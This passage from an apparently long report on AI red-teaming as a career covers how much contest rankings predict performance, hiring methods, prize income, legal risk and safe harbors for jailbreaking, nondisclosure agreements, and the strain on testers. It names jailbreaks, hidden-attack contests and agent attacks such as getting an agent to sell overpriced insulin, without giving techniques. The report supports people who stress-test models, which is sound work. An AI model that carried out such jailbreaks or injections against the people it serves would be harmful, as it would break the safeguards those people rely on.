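
| | Other skills: 1 | Other skills: 2 | Other skills: 3 |
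|---|---|---|---|
| Contest score: 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Contest score: 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 (hired) |
| Contest score: 3 | 5 | 7 (hired) | 9 (hired) |

Among all nine applicants, the correlation between contest score and performance is 0.45. The employer hires everyone whose two scores add up to at least 5. Of the three people hired, the two with the top contest score perform at 7 and 9, an average of 8, and the one with a lower contest score also performs at 8. The correlation among these three is zero, so an employer who checks only its own staff will conclude that contest scores don't predict performance.

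If other skills matter three times as much as contest skill, a high contest rank even looks harmful, because the two contest stars perform at 9 and 12, an average of 10.5, while their colleague performs at 11. But among people with equal other skills, those with better contest scores still do better work.

*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) uses simulated applicants to show that the employer's mistake was to give the contest too much weight. When the simulated company hired perfectly, contest skill correlated with performance among its staff at almost 0.2, but when it relied too heavily on contests, the correlation became negative. The post still recommends giving contests some weight, because every measure of ability is imprecise and several together are better than one.

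Selection can also create a negative correlation where none existed. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) describes a hypothetical university that scores candidates from 0 to 100 on both contests and job performance, and admits those with a total of at least 150. A candidate who scores 100 on contests needs only 50 on job performance, while one who scores 60 needs 90. If the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread among candidates, their correlation among those admitted is −0.5.

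### How many top-ranked people would be good hires

In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that turn a correlation into the share of new employees who will be good at the job. The calculation also needs the base rate (the share of applicants who would do the job well) and the selection ratio (the share the employer hires). It assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. The table below gives the expected number of good hires out of 100.

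| Correlation | Half of applicants suitable, top 20% hired | Half suitable, top 5% hired | One in five suitable, top 20% hired | One in five suitable, top 5% hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 61 | 66 | 28 | 33 |
| 0.35 | 70 | 78 | 36 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 78 | 88 | 44 | 58 |

*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* works through an example with a correlation of 0.35, where half of applicants are suitable and the top 20% are hired. That correlation is close to the average for work samples. If 500 contestants applied and the employer hired the top 100, about 70 of those hired would be suitable, compared with 50 if it had hired at random.

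This is a real improvement, but 30 of the 100 would still be poor hires. A small company that hired three people this way would have about a 34% chance that all three were good. About 180 suitable contestants would also miss out, though even a perfect method would have left out 150, because the employer had only 100 jobs for 250 suitable people.

If only one applicant in five is suitable and the correlation is the same, hiring the top 20% by rank gives 36 suitable hires out of 100. That is nearly double the 20 expected from hiring at random, but most of the new staff are still unsuitable. *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes* explains that selection tests help most when the employer hires a small share of applicants and about half of all applicants are suitable.

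Nobody knows what share of contestants would make good professionals, and contest scores don't follow a bell curve, since a few people often produce most of the breaks. The figures are therefore only a guide, but they suggest that a high rank is a good reason to interview someone and a poor basis for a job offer.

### How much weight a rank deserves

Rankings deserve some weight because a rank is much harder to fake than a screenshot or a line on a résumé. A rank can also help people without degrees or contacts get noticed when their applications might otherwise go unread. Unlike a school record, it can improve with a few months of practice.

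Open entry doesn't guarantee a diverse group of contestants. Only 11 of the 195 people in the survey by Wee and colleagues were women. Work samples can also produce large gaps between groups. Sackett and colleagues report an average difference between Black and white candidates of 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 on structured interviews. No equivalent figures seem to exist for jailbreaking contests, but employers shouldn't assume that a leaderboard is fair just because anyone can join.

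The main argument against rankings is that they reward free time, speed and repeated use of one trick, and mostly don't measure the judgment and record-keeping that clients pay for. Rankings may also become less reliable as employers start to use them. One commenter under Arpa's post blamed an increase in cheating at programming contests on the belief that a high rating leads to a good job. Jailbreaking contests have the same weakness, and AI agents that can attack models make cheating easier.

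A high rank on difficult, recent targets should probably get an applicant to the next stage. A missing or mediocre rank is much weaker evidence, because many capable people never enter or can spare only a few evenings.

### What an employer could add

Most contests don't require a written report, so one is the obvious thing to add to a hiring test. Silent Signal's *Story of a Pentester Recruitment 2025* (2025) describes how the security company, which has about 20 people, hires penetration testers. Candidates had to attack a specially built web application and write a report as if for a real client. They had 72 hours, much longer than the task required, so that they could fit it around work, study and family. If the report was good enough, the founders, who also work as testers, invited the candidate to an interview that began with a discussion of it.

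An AI company could do the same with a simple agent. Candidates would choose what to test, state how often each attack worked and argue for a severity rating. The employer could also ask them to suggest a fix and check that it didn't make the agent refuse harmless requests. This would cover almost every row of the first table in this section and would take a few hours of an experienced tester's time.

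Discussing the report with the candidate matters more now that a language model can write a convincing one. The interviewer could ask why the candidate abandoned an approach, or what result would have changed the severity rating. Asking every candidate the same main questions and scoring the answers against fixed criteria would make the discussion a structured interview, the method with the highest average validity in the 2022 estimates.

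Combining methods should also help. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 across all combinations of five common selection methods, including each method alone. None of the five was a contest, so this doesn't show how much a contest would add. But in the example where half of applicants are suitable and the top 20% are hired, expected good hires would rise from 70 to 78 per 100 if contest rank, a report and an interview together reached a validity of 0.50.

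A paid trial could test qualities that a single report can't test, such as how someone responds when an engineer disputes a finding. At the $50 to $80 an hour that Trajectory Labs offered its contractors, a 40-hour trial would cost between $2,000 and $3,200, much less than several months' salary for the wrong person. Someone with a full-time job may be unable to take a week off, so evening or weekend hours would be fairer.

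Employers could also start collecting the missing evidence by recording each candidate's contest rank and report score before hiring. A year later, a manager who hasn't seen the rank or the score would rate the person's work. Employers should include some people with modest ranks who did well on the report, because data on contest stars alone would reproduce Google's problem. One company would need years to hire enough people, but several companies using the same rating form could pool their results and have enough data much sooner.

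## Income, legal protection and personal strain

Contestants do most of their practice before any employer pays them, and prize money covers very little of that time. Gray Swan awarded $171,800 in its spring 2025 challenge and $40,000 in a later contest on hidden attacks, or about $86 per participant in each. In the spring challenge, 161 people won an average of about $1,070, and the other 92% of participants won nothing.

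The table gives rough estimates of hourly pay, based on the attempt counts in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* and an assumed two minutes per attempt.

| | Spring 2025 challenge | Contest on hidden attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings | $86 | $86 |
| Attempts per participant | 900 | 585 |
| Hours per participant | 30 | 20 |
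| Average pay per hour | $2.86 | $4.42 |

Two minutes per attempt is a guess, but contests would pay less than contract work even at a much faster pace. To average $50 an hour, the lowest rate Trajectory Labs offered its contractors, contestants would have had to make an attempt every seven seconds in the spring challenge and every 11 seconds in the later contest.

The best contestants can earn much more. Clovis Mint's $9,262 from the spring challenge equals 185 hours of work at $50 an hour, so he beat that rate if he worked less than about six hours a day for the month. Few people can count on such a result, and contests with that much prize money don't run every month.

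Kameron Bettridge, the hobbyist whom Forbes profiled, would have needed to finish each of his Arena challenges within 12 minutes to earn $50 an hour. His $10,000 could matter much more to someone without a salary, but that person would also find it harder to wait a year for it.

Contracts pay better but can end suddenly. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a writer it calls Katya. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. She later accepted a job there, which required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Two eight-hour days at $45 an hour would have earned her $720. Katya wrote and graded examples rather than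 attacking models, but a red-teamer hired project by project runs the same risk.

### Who can afford unpaid practice

Entry is often free, as it was for Gray Swan's side contest at DEF CON in 2025, so practice mainly takes time. Someone who gives up 30 hours of paid work at $20 an hour loses $600 and can expect $86 in return. A student with a free month loses much less and can more easily put in the long hours that help contestants rank higher on leaderboards.

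Contestants may also have to wait for small winnings. Someone who won the average amount in the spring challenge would have fallen short of Gray Swan's minimum payout and would have had to win more in a later contest before collecting anything.

Prizes of this size are worth most in countries with low wages, but some people there can't receive them. Zero Day Initiative, which runs contests for hacking ordinary software, admits only adults and bars residents of countries under US embargo or sanctions. Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, written for a contest in which people submitted questions, also rule out prizes for people under sanctions. Under these terms, winners are responsible for paying any tax and checking that they may legally accept the money in their own country. The terms also exclude current contractors of Scale AI, the contest's sponsor, from winning, so a newcomer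 who gets contract work with a sponsor may lose a source of prize money.

American companies that run jailbreaking contests have to obey US sanctions law, so a talented hobbyist in Iran could practice on a freely downloadable model for years and still have no lawful way to collect an American prize.

Identity checks exclude people too. Organisers need a winner's legal name to check it against a sanctions list, so some people may have to choose between anonymity and payment. Organisers of private programs often ask for more information. OpenAI, for example, asks Bio Bounty applicants for an affiliation, which a self-taught hobbyist may not have. Nationality can also determine who may use a model, as it did when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

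### Testing without an invitation

Contestants and bounty hunters have permission to attack the systems named in the rules, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot at home usually doesn't. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much red-teaming research, including jailbreaks. A developer could close the researcher's account or go to court.

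Account bans are the more immediate risk. The researchers knew of accounts suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney during public-interest research, with Midjourney responsible for the most suspensions. The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, had helped show that Midjourney's model reproduced other people's work. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when a company also blocks the old credit card and email address. A ban from ChatGPT could also keep an aspiring professional out of OpenAI's Bio Bounty, which accepts only people who already have a ChatGPT account.

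The legal risk of jailbreaking a chatbot is hard to judge. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they have. Users clearly have permission to send messages to a chatbot, but it is much less clear whether tricking it into breaking its rules exceeds that permission. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

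Some violations of Section 1201 are crimes if a person commits them willfully and for private financial gain. Someone who attacks models in the hope of a reward could therefore face greater legal risk than someone who does it out of curiosity. In 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and research on models' hateful or false answers may not count as security research.

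Longpre and colleagues give examples of legal threats against security researchers, and note that OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking its model when the newspaper sued it over copyright. These examples justify caution, though they don't show that a lawsuit against a hobbyist is likely. Fear of a lawsuit can still affect research. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that uncertainty gave them a reason to choose less sensitive topics and to share findings only with close contacts. These accounts may understate the effect because they don't include people who were too worried to start such research.

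The paper proposes that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, would commit a developer not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its disclosure rules, and to treat their work as authorized under computer-misuse law. If someone else sued these researchers, the developer would make it known that they had acted in good faith.

The second promise, a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also let independent reviewers decide on applications for research access. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and stop testing if they came across private data.

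Criminals would also call themselves researchers, so the proposal judges people by their conduct afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would break the disclosure rules and lose the protection. This works well for lawsuits, which happen after the event, but less well for decisions about accounts, because a developer has to decide quickly whether to block a suspicious user. The paper therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That would help a doctoral student more than a hobbyist with no institution, who would depend mostly on the appeals process.

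In response to a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the limits remained ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research but reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. A safe harbor with this condition protects researchers much less, because the company might decide against someone whose findings embarrass it.

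Protection for jailbreakers was still patchy in 2026. Jailbreaks are out of scope in Anthropic's public bounty, so the program's safe harbor may not cover uninvited jailbreakers. Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports through other channels, but a company that accepts such reports hasn't necessarily promised to keep the finder's account open.

Contests with written rules are the safest place for a beginner to practice. A downloaded model is a good alternative because there is no account to lose, though its license still applies. In some countries, knowingly generating certain content, especially images and video, can be a crime even on a downloaded model and even for red-teaming. A company's safe harbor does not protect anyone from criminal charges.

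### What nondisclosure agreements cost a career

Confidentiality protects the public while a flaw is unfixed. It may need to continue after the first company fixes the flaw, because attacks often work on other companies' models too. But under an agreement as broad as the one for OpenAI's Bio Bounty, a tester could do excellent work for months and have nothing to show the next employer.

The simple career-concerns model used earlier for hobbyists' reputations can roughly estimate the loss. Suppose ability and luck vary equally, so that an employer gives a record of *n* results a weight of *n* / (*n* + 1). A tester with two public results and ten private ones should get a weight of 12/13, or 92%, but a new employer sees only the two public results and gives them a weight of 2/3, or 67%. If all ten private results were for one client, that client knows the tester's ability better than its competitors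 do, and can probably rehire the tester for less than they would pay if they saw the full record.

Nobody seems to have measured how much nondisclosure agreements reduce red-teamers' pay or job offers, but there is some evidence of a wider career problem. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied red-teamers together with content moderators, who review harmful posts, and data labelers, who sort material for training AI. Many participants saw little chance of promotion. One said the way to grow was to learn a new skill and leave, and another felt the skills they were developing gave them few opportunities. Participants also struggled to find out what their work had achieved, because the material was so sensitive.

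A confidentiality agreement with an end date would be much better for testers. Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers keep a flaw confidential until an agreed time after reporting it, usually 90 days. That seems reasonable for a flaw engineers can fix in a few weeks, but too short for a universal jailbreak that helps with biological weapons and still works on several models.

If a company insists on permanent secrecy, testers can still ask before signing for permission to name the client, state how many rounds they took part in and describe the general type of flaw. They can also ask a manager who has seen the work to act as a reference. Testers who get none of these concessions may want to keep entering public contests so that they continue to add to their public record.

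### Why the work can be distressing

Some assignments, such as trying to make an agent sell overpriced insulin, are unlikely to distress the tester. Others involve child abuse, suicide or racist violence, and the tester may have to invent the request, read the answer closely enough to judge it, and then write a report about it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* noted in December 2024 that there was little research on how this work affects people.

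Some of the best evidence of personal strain comes from Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming. Participants described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Some also described moral injury, the guilt or shame of having done or witnessed something that violates one's values. One participant described the job as "scarring [their] brain for money." Another had read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers write, and then had to bring that language back to the team.

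Red-teamers have a particular reason to feel guilty, because they caused the model to produce the material. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. One interviewee preferred working from a prepared list of prompts, which let them think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." Automated attackers might reduce guilt in the same way, but someone would still have to read the results.

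Long hours seem to make the strain worse. Across all 67 people, poorer sleep correlated with the number of hours spent on content without a break (0.43) and with weekly hours (0.36). These correlations don't prove that the hours caused the bad sleep, since people with the longest hours may also have had the worst material. The typical red-teamer in the survey spent 15 hours a week on such content, in stretches of an hour and a half, while most participants overall spent 30 to 40 hours a week, so the red-teamers' results may understate the strain on someone who does the job full-time.

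Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, suggest that playing an attacker is harmful in a way that viewing content isn't. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman when she answered questions incorrectly. The participants knew she wasn't real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress, though less so when she communicated only by text. The experiment makes it plausible that typing cruel requests to a chatbot is stressful. It is much weaker evidence of lasting harm, because it measured reactions to a short session and the participants, unlike red-teamers, weren't trying to protect anyone.

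Some red-teamers have described the strain publicly. WBUR (2024) interviewed Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer, who had written about their red-teaming for The Boston Globe. In a passage that Pendse and colleagues quote, they recall an image of a dead face hanging by its hair and expect to remember it for far too long. They also say the work is never finished, which can make a tester wonder whether it does any good.

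Other red-teamers cope well. Those in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. When the researchers presented their findings to 14 content workers, moral injury was among the problems the group was least inclined to recognise, but only one of the 14 identified as an AI tester, so the group may have been a poor judge of red-teamers' experiences. Nobody knows what share of red-teamers suffer serious harm. Companies helped to recruit people for the 2023 survey, which probably missed anyone who had already quit because of the strain.

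### Support for staff and contractors

Everyone in that survey said they had access to professional support such as therapy. Five of the nine red-teamers had used it, compared with 72% of all participants. One red-teamer didn't feel affected enough to need it. Another said well-being sessions were "not for vendors", meaning workers supplied by outside firms. Nearly four fifths of those surveyed were full-time employees, so this access may not be typical of contract work.

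Contractors often lack the benefits that make therapy affordable. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which covers US data workers generally, lists unpaid training time and a lack of mental health protections among these workers' problems. Contractors also have less freedom to complain, because a client can decline to renew their contract. Pendse and colleagues point out that nondisclosure agreements usually cover the flaws a tester finds but may not cover the tester's feelings about the work. Testers from different companies might therefore be able to support each other, depending on what their agreements say. Contestants who work alone at home have no employer to turn to.

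Developers acknowledge the problem. OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its guidance on outside testing, and Anthropic measured its red-teamers' well-being. At DEF CON in 2024, four red-teamers from Meta urged the audience to "be kind to your red teams!" These are good signs, but a contract that pays for counselling is more useful to a contractor than a published principle.

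Pendse and colleagues recommend several methods from other professions. Actors have routines for leaving a role behind, such as talking to colleagues about how it felt to play it. A red-teamer could similarly use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of each session. Social workers benefit from a varied caseload, so a manager could rotate red-teamers between disturbing and duller subjects. These methods are inexpensive and sensible, but the paper doesn't test them on red-teamers.

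The paper also proposes a professional body that could negotiate for health insurance, as the American actors' union does. Actors qualify if they earn about $27,540 or work more than 106 days. Under the same rule, someone on Trajectory Labs' two-month contract would work too few days to qualify, and would earn enough only if paid close to the top rate of $80 an hour. A scheme for red-teamers would need a lower threshold or a way to count work for several clients together.

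Zhang and colleagues recommend that job advertisements describe the content people will see. One participant called their own team's advertisement "absurdly vague", so applicants may have to ask which harms they will test, how many hours a day they will spend on the worst material and whether they can refuse a subject without losing the contract. Contractors also have reason to ask who pays for counselling and whether it continues after the project ends, since sleep problems and intrusive thoughts can last longer than a two-month contract.
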